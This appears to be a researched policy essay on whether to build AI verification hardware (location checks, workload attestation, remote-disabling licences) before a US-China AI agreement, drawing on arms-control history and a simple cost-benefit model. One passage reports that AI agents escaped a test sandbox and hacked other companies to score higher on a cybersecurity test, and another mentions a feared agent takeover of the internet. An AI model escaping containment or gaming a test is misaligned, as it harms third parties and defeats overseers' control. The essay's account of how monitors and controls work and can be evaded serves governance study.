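# Should AI verification infrastructure be built before there is an international agreement?

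## What would be built, and what could each part do?

Verification means checking that a party is keeping to agreed rules, in a way that party cannot easily fake. Rules for artificial intelligence (AI) might limit the size of the computers a country uses to train AI models, or ban a certain kind of model. Verification infrastructure is the hardware, software, procedures and institutions that make these checks possible, such as a tamper-evident seal on a cabinet, a processor that signs statements about its own activity, or an inspection agency with the right to enter a building.

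As of December 2026, no agreement between the United States and China limits how either develops AI, and most of the infrastructure that could verify such an agreement does not exist. People disagree about whether to build it first. The equipment takes years to produce, which is a reason to start early. But some of it could let one government control or monitor other countries' computers long before any treaty regulates its use. How serious that danger is depends a good deal on the specific part and how far it has been developed.

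### Why an agreement would need checks, and why they centre on chips

Two states that agree to hold back on AI each have a reason to cheat and a reason to suspect the other of cheating. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a security dilemma, in which a party that suspects its rivals of breaking the rules fears falling behind and speeds up, giving its rivals the same fear. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) argues that states are more likely to sign rules they can check. It calls for reliable warning of violations before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage.

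AI models themselves are hard to verify. A trained model is a large file of numbers that is easy to copy and hide. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, concludes that current techniques for reading a model's inner workings cannot reliably verify it for an outsider. The panel focuses on computing power instead, for five reasons. Advanced AI needs huge amounts of computing. The large data centres that supply it are physical and hard to conceal. A state can withhold chips from someone, but it cannot withhold an algorithm that people have already copied. Computing can be measured, for example in operations per second. Finally, few companies supply it, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips, the specialised data-centre processors that train and run large models. O'Gara and colleagues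 add that such chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules for them could leave nearly all other electronics unaffected.

The concentration of the supply chain also has a drawback. The main companies are mostly in the United States or allied countries, and the US government already uses export controls to restrict sales of AI chips abroad. A government outside this group has good reason to ask who designs the checks before asking whether they work.

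A state can do some checking without anyone's permission. Wasil and colleagues list satellite images, heat signatures, power consumption, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers as sources. A state can often use these to tell that a large data centre exists and roughly how big it is, although a determined violator might build underground, or next to a power plant to mask the electricity use. Finding out what the chips inside are computing is much harder from a distance, so a state would need inspectors on site or hardware that helps with verification.

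### Three functions

The help could take the form of location verification, workload verification or remote disabling. All three depend on cryptographic keys. A device that contains a private key, which is a long secret number, can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that device. A device's signed statement about its own identity, software or activity is called an attestation. For each function, it therefore matters who holds the keys, as well as what the function reveals and what it lets its holder do.

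**Location verification** establishes roughly where a chip is. An inspector can do this by walking through a data centre with a list of serial numbers. It can also be done remotely, through ping-based location verification. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a private key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The true distance is usually shorter, partly because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light. An operator can make the chip look farther away than it is by delaying the answer, but cannot make it look nearer unless someone has extracted the private key and put it in another device closer to the server.

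Whoever operates location verification learns each chip's approximate position and can count such chips in a region. The operator does not learn what a chip is running or for whom. As the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out, a developer can rent computing in another country. Location checks would not reveal this, because the chips would still be where their owner declared them. The manufacturer would normally register each chip's key at the factory, and whoever runs the servers would collect the positions. One government could control both the registration and the servers, or an international body could run the servers. The most immediate use is export control, which is the subject of the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025.

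**Workload verification** means proving what computation a chip or data centre has run, such as training or serving a given model. It comes closest to what an agreement on AI would actually regulate, and it also touches the owner's most valuable secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, sketches a way to reconcile the two:

1. While a computation runs, the hardware produces cryptographic commitments. These are short fingerprints of the data and code, which reveal nothing about the content but which no other content will match later.
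2. The checked party hands over the fingerprints and keeps the data.
3. When a check falls due, it brings the data to a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Machines there recompute the fingerprints and confirm that the data are the original ones.
4. Test code then runs on the data, and only the result leaves the building, for instance whether a training run stayed under an agreed size.

The side doing the checking may have secrets too. A test for knowledge of biological weapons contains some of that knowledge, and a party that knows the test in advance can prepare a model to pass it. Harack's scheme therefore hides each side's sensitive content from the other.

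The code that the parties agree to run determines what the holder learns, which could be a single yes or no or much more. The holder gets evidence but no power to stop anything. Trust in that evidence depends on joint control of the neutral site and on the chips that make the fingerprints, whose keys the manufacturer vouches for. The fingerprints cover only declared hardware, so satellites and customs records would still be needed to find secret data centres.

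**Remote disabling** means stopping or slowing a chip from a distance. One method is to send a command, which an operator might block by unplugging the network cable. Another is to require a licence that the chip must renew periodically. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that perform operations only while they hold a valid licence, so unplugging the cable would not keep them running after the licence expires. Whoever holds the private key that signs the commands or licences decides whether a chip is stopped or slowed. Remote disabling reveals almost no information, and strictly it is enforcement rather than verification, because a state can check compliance without being able to switch anything off. O'Gara and colleagues include it because they expect that the ability to enforce would build confidence in mutual compliance.

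A designer can combine these functions. Geolocking, which O'Gara and colleagues mention, combines a location check with remote disabling to make a chip stop working in a prohibited place. A buyer who accepts the location check will want to know whether the same chip contains a way to act on the result.

### Devices added to a data centre and functions inside the chip

Much of the disagreement over early building is about where the equipment sits. Some of it can sit beside the chips, such as the UN Scientific Advisory Board's examples of tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the connections between chips. A power meter shows how hard the chips are working. A connection monitor shows how much data they exchange, which is useful because training a leading model requires very fast communication among a great many chips. Both devices can attest to their measurements and to not having been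 tampered with, but they can't show what the chips are computing.

Other functions, known as hardware-enabled mechanisms, would be built into the chip or its firmware (the low-level software that controls it) to report on the chip's use or restrict it. In the most ambitious version, the UN Scientific Advisory Board writes, the mechanism lies in the path that data and code take through the chip, so it could attest to any property of the computation or even enforce one. The board says it could perhaps do so without exposing secrets, even to a state that physically tampers with it.

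If an agreement collapses, the operator can remove a meter and the chips will run as before. The other side will notice because the meter's attestations stop, but it loses only its ability to monitor the chips. A function built into the silicon stays for the life of the chip, and the owner can be sure of getting rid of it only by buying other chips. This permanence appeals to the side doing the checking because a cheat cannot remove the function, but it is a danger to the owner if relations go bad.

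O'Gara and colleagues note that some mechanisms need no change to the hardware, because a firmware or driver update can build on security features that chips already have. An update can also remove the function later. But these chips normally accept only firmware that their manufacturer has signed, so the choice belongs to the manufacturer, not the owner.

Coverage also matters, because a power meter works beside any company's chips, while a function built into American chips covers only those. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that there was "a paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced American AI chip that China can buy under licence, as the Chinese build up their own supply (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent has an interest in presenting US policy as firm, and he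 also thinks the Chinese industry is many years behind. Still, if Chinese data centres do fill up with Chinese chips, functions built into American chips will reach a shrinking share of the computing power in the country that an agreement would most need to cover. Verification would then depend on added devices, or on Chinese manufacturers agreeing to build in equivalent functions.

### Four stages

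"Building verification infrastructure" can mean anything from a doctoral thesis to a switch on a working supercomputer. It helps to distinguish four stages: research, prototypes, inactive features in shipped chips (switched off until someone has authority to use them), and features in use. To see why, suppose an American company designs an AI chip with a circuit for operating licences and sells it to a data centre in Malaysia.

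At the research stage, the circuit is a published design that engineers debate and try to break on paper. Nobody's computing depends on it, and the main risk is that the idea spreads to people who would use it badly.

Then the company makes fifty prototypes. They sit in laboratories with test keys, and the company pays outsiders to attack them with probes and lasers. If the outsiders find a flaw, the company has to redesign the prototype. It can switch off all fifty without harming anyone.

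Next, the company puts the same circuit, switched off, into a hundred thousand chips for sale. The customer in Malaysia still runs its models at full speed, but its position has changed more than at any other step, because it cannot remove the circuit and has only the company's word that the circuit is off. One signed firmware update could turn it on. The company holds the key for signing that update, the US government might order the company to use it, and a thief might steal it.

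At the last stage, the update has gone out and each chip needs a new licence every thirty days. A decision in Washington, a stolen key or a technical fault at the licensing office can then halt the data centre. This is also the first stage at which the circuit is useful to an agreement.

The circuit's design is the same at the last stage as it was in the prototype, but the number of owners who depend on it and the authority of the person with the key have changed. The consequences would have been milder with a different function. If the circuit had only answered location requests, misuse at the last stage would have exposed where the chips were but left them running. If the company had delivered a meter to bolt on, the customer could have chosen not to install it.

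The three functions are at different stages today, and workload verification spans several of those stages. It would build on confidential computing, which runs code on private data without revealing the data, and which Nvidia already includes in its Hopper and Blackwell chips for commercial reasons. Harack reports a demonstration in which OpenMined (a non-profit), the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected code together and ran it on private data from more than one of them. He thinks the method could work at scale now, but the participants in the demonstration all wanted it to succeed. Harack would not bet on current confidential computing against a capable state that tried hard to break it, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board also doubts that it is secure against every state.

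A version suitable for use between rivals is still at the research stage. The board reports that expert estimates range from production at scale in two years, for tens of millions of dollars, to total impossibility. This range suggests that the experts disagree about whether anyone can make a chip that resists tampering by its owner, as well as about the schedule. There is demand for such tools. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies have signed the Pacing the Frontier statement, which calls for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. But in Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible. The same doubt about tampering applies to more general designs, such as flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, in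 which a secure part of the chip would enforce rules that the parties can later update.

### Where diplomacy stands

Governments have begun to talk about AI, but not about anything that these functions could check. On 20 September 2026, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks did not cover export controls on chips, although those are what Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails that same week.

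Within days of the proposal, after Trump met President Xi Jinping at the White House, both governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements side by side. They are almost identical, except that the U.S. one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Neither defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear how serious an incident must be to use the channel or what each side would tell the other. Such a channel depends on each government reporting on itself, so it is not verification, though it might one day be used to share verification results.

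Bessent went a little further in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips again, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

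Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told reporters they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. China's one-line official account was that the two countries should communicate more, prevent security risks and keep AI "always under human control". Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, had hoped for more, and expects appeals to each side's self-interest to achieve more than a top-level accord. Bessent reported a more specific understanding, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side has explained how that would work. The infrastructure under discussion is also poorly suited to verifying it, because a chip's location and the model it ran don't show whether an officer approved a strike.

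By early December 2026, the US and Chinese governments had a dialogue, an incident channel and a shared phrase about human control, but no limits on chips, training runs or models for anyone to verify. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

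## Why build before there is an agreement?

The case for building early is an argument about time, and it has four steps:

1. Governments may come to want an agreement on AI suddenly.
2. The means of checking one take years to develop and install.
3. If the work starts only when governments want the agreement, they will have to go without, or settle for cruder and more intrusive checks.
4. Early work costs little, and governments can drop it if they turn out not to need it.

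Supporters often compare building verification infrastructure early to buying a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something later at a set price. The comparison holds only while the infrastructure costs little and whoever builds it can still abandon it. The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that a lack of verification is one of the things keeping governments from agreeing.

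### Could governments want an agreement suddenly?

Opinion inside the leading AI companies changed a great deal in 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the change to a series of disclosures. On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

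A week later, employees of these companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time". But competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. Their one request is that the US government support international work to "develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

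This is a narrow request. The signatories do not ask any company to slow down now, and they do not mention chips or verification. The word "develop" covers research and prototypes but not installation. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and said they wanted only the possibility of a later pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

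Some signatories go further in their own comments, several of which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wants to build the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination" now, because many experts think AI systems could start rapidly improving their own successors within two years. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government gets involved.

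The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 names on the first day, and the statement had 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) wrote about it. Most employees had not signed by the first evening. A tally reproduced by thezvi, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, put the share at about 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Those who didn't sign don't necessarily oppose the statement, but the signatures show support from only a minority of staff, including some senior figures.

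Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it as companies. OpenAI wrote that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording. Anthropic had already made a conditional promise in June, in a passage that Slashdot reproduced. It expected to slow down or pause if systems existed that let developers verify each other's restraint, as long as the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic doesn't have to act on the promise until somebody builds those systems, but it has named verification as the condition.

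Opponents answered within hours. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation, objected that a global pacing body would not constrain China and would leave America more vulnerable (The AI Daily Brief, *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down*, 2026). These are good objections to a one-sided slowdown, but they have less force against research on verification, which is meant to let each side slow down only when it can see the other doing so. Verification will not make Beijing want to slow down, however.

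Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied that the signatories were asking the government to stop work that they could stop themselves. Most of them would answer that a company that stops alone loses its place to a less careful rival. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, disagrees. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes a comment in which Irving argues that the danger is already great enough for a company to gain by stopping alone, and that each company that stops makes it easier for the next. If he is right, a slowdown could begin without verification, though it would probably need some to last.

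Other critics suspect that the large companies want rules that keep smaller competitors out. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, similarly concludes that American executives who call for a slowdown are trying to maintain their market dominance. Whether or not that is fair, a Chinese official who believes it will be wary of any device that comes out of the executives' campaign.

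Companies cannot sign a treaty, so how fast governments change their minds matters most. There is some evidence that the US government can change its policy abruptly. The Trump administration had long favoured light regulation, yet Nolan reports that in the two months before the statement it was restricting the release of advanced models, with few published rules. Export controls forced the suspension of two Anthropic models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another model.

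In 2026 there was one clear case of companies changing their position within months, but none of two rival governments doing so. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of each other. The White House did not follow them. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists Trump's resistance and competition with China among the main obstacles to a slowdown. It quotes Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, who said the coordination required was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. The incident channel and the dialogue that followed later that month fall far short of limits on AI.

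### How long would the building take?

Some verification functions could be ready within weeks, while others may never be possible. For a chip that could prove what it has run even while a hostile state owns it, estimates from the UN Scientific Advisory Board's experts ranged from two years to impossible. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, found that many of the best technical solutions are not yet feasible.

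When factories start making such chips, data centres will still be full of older ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every year, and that every new chip has the function from the first day of production. The function would be in half of all computing power after one year, three-quarters after two years and seven-eighths after three. But the remaining eighth would be as large as the entire stock on the day production began, and could train any model that the whole world could have trained on that day. The parties would have to scrap those older chips, attach monitoring devices to them or send inspectors. Even on the optimistic estimate of two years to production, then, it would take three years for the function to reach half of the world's computing power.

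Procedures that depend on people are much faster to set up. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles. The American government created its inspection agency the next month, and by July 1988 inspectors were at work on Soviet bases. Their task was easier than an AI inspector's would be, since missiles are large objects that a person can count, and both countries had been watching each other by satellite for over twenty years. Still, the two rivals set up an elaborate inspection system in about seven months, starting only after they had signed the treaty.

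The nearest equivalent in AI is Amodei's proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that each leading company give outside evaluators ongoing access like its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and how it trains its models. He calls this the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has committed to giving this access without waiting for anyone else. The access requires offices, badges and laptops, but no new hardware.

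Some simple algebra shows which kinds of infrastructure gain from an early start. Suppose that governments first want an agreement T years from now, and that they will then wait W years for the means to check it before the moment passes. Something that takes L years to build and install will be ready after a late start if L ≤ W. It will be ready after a start today if L ≤ T + W. Starting today therefore makes the difference only when

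W < L ≤ T + W.

If demand for verification comes in two years and lasts for one, starting early matters for anything that takes between one and three years to prepare. Evaluators and inspectors might need only six months, so governments could wait for the demand before preparing them, though some practice beforehand would help. Power meters and connection monitors probably fall within the one-to-three-year range. Workload verification built into new chips might just be ready in time if the optimists are right. Otherwise it would arrive too late even if work started now.

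A shorter deadline changes which measures should come first. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a large group of misbehaving AI agents could take over much of the internet. If governments want an agreement in one year and will wait one more year, only measures that take less than two years can be ready. People who expect a crisis that soon have little reason to start with new chips and should instead work on inspectors, added devices and firmware updates for existing chips.

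One argument for waiting is that AI is making research faster. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In one experiment, AI agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% at a cost of roughly $18,000, although their method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. If agents could do the same for verification, a programme that starts in 2028 might quickly catch up with one that starts now.

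This acceleration would help most with software and with finding flaws in designs. It would help less with manufacturing chips, fitting devices in thousands of server halls, or giving Chinese and American engineers enough time with the same equipment to trust it. It would also mean that governments need the result sooner. On balance, it weakens the argument for rushing the research but leaves the argument about installation largely intact.

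### What would a late start leave?

Scher and Thiergart observe that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace technology that does not exist yet. A late start would therefore not rule out an agreement, but people would have to do what devices might have done, and they would see more. Giving an evaluator a company laptop is tolerable when an American company invites an American non-profit, but a Chinese official with the same laptop in the same office could learn a great deal that no agreement requires.

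The kind of agreement also matters. Huamani and Chan summarise four possible agreements, which Amodei ranked by difficulty. The easiest is a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Next comes an agreement to test models before release, and then a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves. The hardest is a substantial limit on the overall pace of development, or even a pause.

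Each would need different checks. To verify testing before release, the other side has to know that the model a company runs is the one the testers examined, which is a task for workload verification. Verifying a speed limit requires knowing how much computing power goes into AI research. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power between capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would check that the computers they can see are doing what the company says, and that the company has no others.

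Lifland argues, with only medium confidence, that nearly every plan to slow AI needs such disclosures, unless it is as extreme as switching off the chips. Otherwise, a cheat can do whatever a rule forbids on computers that nobody monitors. His proposal is for companies under domestic audit, where a court can punish a false report. But if he is right, governments without workload verification can choose only between mild agreements that rest largely on trust and a drastic one that outsiders can check by looking at the electricity supply. Moderate agreements, which governments would probably find easiest to accept, need the most preparation.

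Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects governments to try to slow AI at some point, whether or not they are ready. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) warns that unless people work out the mechanisms and their enforcement now, policymakers will later turn to a flawed version. He also thinks nobody yet knows what pacing, or slowing AI, would mean in practice. That is a good reason to do research, but it makes it hard to say which equipment to install.

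However, crude checks are not always intrusive. An inspector who confirms that a data centre is switched off learns almost nothing about its owner's models, though losing the use of the computers may harm the owner far more than revealing secrets would. The third step of the argument is therefore strongest as a modest claim that governments could still reach some agreement after a late start, but they would have fewer options and would have to give up more secrets or more computing.

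### Is early work cheap and reversible?

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, make the most general case for building early. Under a strategy they call "radical optionality", they argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now, while building the capacity to regulate it competently if very powerful systems arrive. In a summary of their essay, Bullock (2026) argues that nobody knows when such systems will come or how dangerous they will be, so strict rules today might sacrifice benefits for nothing, and a government that hasn't prepared might be helpless later. Bullock adds that some measures avoid this dilemma because they improve security without significantly hindering innovation.

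The measures Bullock lists are legal and institutional. They include protection for whistleblowers, duties on companies to report and be open about risks, secure sharing of information within and between governments, better pay and hiring for experts, stronger security at AI companies, and a supply of organisations able to evaluate models. The summary includes no hardware measures, such as location verification, workload verification or remote disabling.

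The reasoning can still apply to some hardware. Research on tamper-resistant chips passes Bullock's test because it expands what a government can do later without slowing any company down. Fifty prototypes in a laboratory pass too. An inactive feature in a hundred thousand chips is harder to judge. It doesn't slow anyone down either, but it gives whoever holds the key more options and leaves the chips' owner with fewer. Winter and Bullock are concerned with what a government can do about companies under its own laws. When the chips are in another country, giving one state this option can make the other state more vulnerable.

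Even for domestic powers, Bullock concedes that he cannot promise nobody will abuse the new authority. He writes that to a libertarian, the strategy may look like handing the government a hammer and promising that it will not start imagining nails. The AI Daily Brief, criticising *Pacing the Frontier*, says more bluntly that power handed to a government does not come back. That is too strong as a general rule, since legislatures do repeal laws and let them expire. But repeal, which ends a reporting duty at once, cannot remove a circuit from a chip that is already in a foreign data centre.

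Research and prototyping are cheap and reversible. The optimists among the UN board's experts put even production at scale in the tens of millions of dollars, which is small next to the cost of a single large data centre. But the work is much harder to reverse once chips with a verification function have shipped. This is a problem for the argument from lead time, because installation takes up much of that time. A government that does only the reversible work will save perhaps two years out of three or four, and to save the rest it has to begin installation, which it cannot easily undo.

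Stockpiling added devices, such as power meters and connection monitors, would shorten the wait for verification without leaving a foreign key inside anyone's computer. The devices would monitor nobody while in storage, and technicians could install them within months of an agreement. However, they might become obsolete before anyone needed them, and they would not verify workloads.

### Is missing verification what stands in the way?

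If governments do not want to limit AI, even the best verification system will go unused. Building early is useful only if there are agreements that governments would sign if compliance were easier to check. The history of arms control suggests that verification problems do sometimes block agreements, but also that better technology often fails to solve those problems.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explains why states seldom agree to limit weapons even though arms races are expensive for both sides. Monitoring lets a state see whether its rival is cheating, but it also reveals information that would be useful in a war against that rival, such as where its forces are and how weak they have become. An agreement needs enough monitoring to detect cheating but not so much that it endangers the state under inspection, and often no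 such level exists. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War. They estimate that those arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

The idea fits in one line. Let D be the least that monitoring must reveal for cheating to come to light in time, and let S be the most that a state can reveal and still feel safe. An agreement is possible only if

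D ≤ S.

Most weapons inspectors reduce uncertainty about cheating by looking at more, which takes them closer to S. Cryptography might instead lower D. If a chip can prove that a training run stayed under a limit and reveal nothing else, the other side can confirm compliance at very little risk to the chip's owner. This is the best reason to think that research on verification could make possible agreements that are impossible today. It applies to privacy-preserving workload verification but not to remote disabling, which provides neither side with information about compliance and gives a state something new to fear.

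Better instruments helped narrow the dispute over a nuclear test ban but did not settle it. From 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests. Each side could detect explosions in the air or under water from a distance, but the tremor from a small underground explosion could resemble an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted the right to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors every year, and at first asked for about twenty inspections. By early 1963 they had come down to seven, partly because seismologists had become better at telling explosions from earthquakes. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three.

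Neither side would close the gap. Khrushchev saw inspections as a cover for spying, and President John F. Kennedy doubted that the US Senate would accept so few. In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which they could check with their own instruments. Underground tests continued for almost three more decades.

In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, the number of yearly inspections the Americans required (D) had fallen from twenty to seven, while the number the Soviets would accept (S) was stuck at three. It is hard to believe that seven inspections a year would have deterred a cheat and three would not. The two sides had also not settled how an inspection would work. The gap that remained in 1963 was political. It came from Soviet fear of espionage and American fear of the Senate, and a better seismograph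 alone could not have closed it that summer. The earlier work had still removed most of the original difference, and the bans that the parties did sign were the ones they already knew how to verify.

Political change later made the Soviet Union more willing to accept inspections. In the missile treaty of 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev's government allowed inspections on Soviet soil that were far more intrusive than anything Khrushchev had refused. Moscow had changed its view of how much it could safely show, without any major breakthrough in inspection technology.

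The obstacles to an AI agreement that officials and analysts name are still mostly political. Trump does not want to lose America's lead over China, and the American and Chinese governments have not yet discussed a limit that would need verification. But verification comes up as soon as anyone describes a serious agreement. An analysis of Anthropic's June proposal from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that a pause would depend on effective verification and on both American and Chinese participation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the same proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". Missing verification is therefore best seen as a second obstacle, behind the political one. Removing it early will not bring an agreement until the politics change, but if they change quickly, it could decide whether the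 change leads to an agreement.

Building verification infrastructure early might raise the chance that governments seek an agreement, because a working demonstration could persuade a government that had dismissed verification as impossible. It could also lower that chance if a rival government sees the preparations as a threat.

### A simple model of gains and losses

A short formula combines these considerations. Let p be the chance that governments seek an agreement and would conclude one if they could verify it. Let r₁ be the chance that verification is ready in time after an early start, and r₀ the chance after a late one. Let B be the value of an agreement that the parties can verify. If everyone waits, the expected value is p·r₀·B.

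Starting early raises the chance of being ready to r₁. But suppose that it also breeds distrust, which lowers the chance that governments seek an agreement by d. The expected value is then (p − d)·r₁·B. The early start also has a cost, K, and it adds a chance, q, that someone abuses the infrastructure and does harm worth H. The gain from starting early, compared with waiting, is therefore

Gain = p(r₁ − r₀)B − d·r₁·B − K − qH.

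If p = 0.2, r₁ = 0.6, r₀ = 0.2, B = 100, d = 0.03, K = 1, q = 0.05 and H = 40, better readiness adds 8 units. Distrust subtracts 1.8, the work itself 1 and the risk of abuse 2, which leaves a net gain of 3.2. If distrust lowers the chance of an agreement by ten percentage points instead of three, it subtracts 6 units and the result is a net loss of 1. The gain reaches zero when the chance falls by about 8.3 points, from 20% to just under 12%.

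All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured any of them, and the result is useful only for seeing which assumptions matter.

| Assumption changed | Values | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | as above | +3.2 |
| Early building breeds much more distrust | d = 0.10 | −1.0 |
| Governments are unlikely to want an agreement | p = 0.05 | −2.8 |
| Inspectors could fill much of the gap after a late start | r₀ = 0.4 | −0.8 |
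| Early building makes an agreement more likely | d = −0.03 | +6.8 |
| Research and prototypes only | r₁ = 0.4, d = 0.01, K = 0.5, q = 0.005 | +2.9 |

The case for building early is fragile in this model. The political doubts of 1963 would lower p, and a low p turns the gain into a loss. The gain also becomes a loss if one believes that human inspectors could do most of the verification at short notice, as they did in 1988.

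Stopping at prototypes halves the improvement in readiness but keeps most of the net gain, because it avoids nearly all of the distrust and abuse. If distrust is three times as large as assumed, the net gain from research and prototypes falls only from 2.9 to 2.1, while the net gain from the full programme falls from 3.2 to −0.4. These figures depend on the guess that a prototype alarms a rival much less than a shipped chip does, which may not hold if the rival expects shipping to follow.

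The formula also adds up benefits and harms as though they all fell to one party. An agreement would benefit both sides, but the harm from abuse would fall mainly on the side that does not control the infrastructure. If only Washington could use a switch, an official there might reasonably put H close to zero, while an official in Beijing might put it higher than the value of the agreement.

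## Could one government use remote disabling to coerce others?

Washington and Beijing would probably disagree most about the harm from abuse if the infrastructure included remote disabling. No government is known to have remotely switched off another country's AI chips, so the evidence comes from written proposals, past uses of economic pressure, and a US order in June 2026 that cut off two AI models for users worldwide.

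### How an operating licence works

The main design for remote disabling is the renewable operating licence, which would typically work as follows:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer puts a private key, different for every chip, into a protected part of the chip known as the security module. The module also holds a public key for checking the signatures on licences.
2. The chip ships with its first licence, a short signed message that contains its serial number and a limit, such as an expiry date.
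3. Before the limit arrives, the chip sends a renewal request. It signs the request with its private key and includes a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old reply.
4. The licensing office looks up the serial number and decides whether to sign a new licence.
5. The security module checks the signature. If the limit passes without a valid new licence, the module stops the chip or slows it down.

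A licence can also limit the number of calculations a chip performs. *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI*, Castro's article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, describes a version of this from the research organisation RAND. Suppose Nvidia sells 10,000 chips to an Indian company, which passes them on to a Chinese firm. Nvidia or the US government can then refuse further licences, and the chips become useless once they have used up their allowance.

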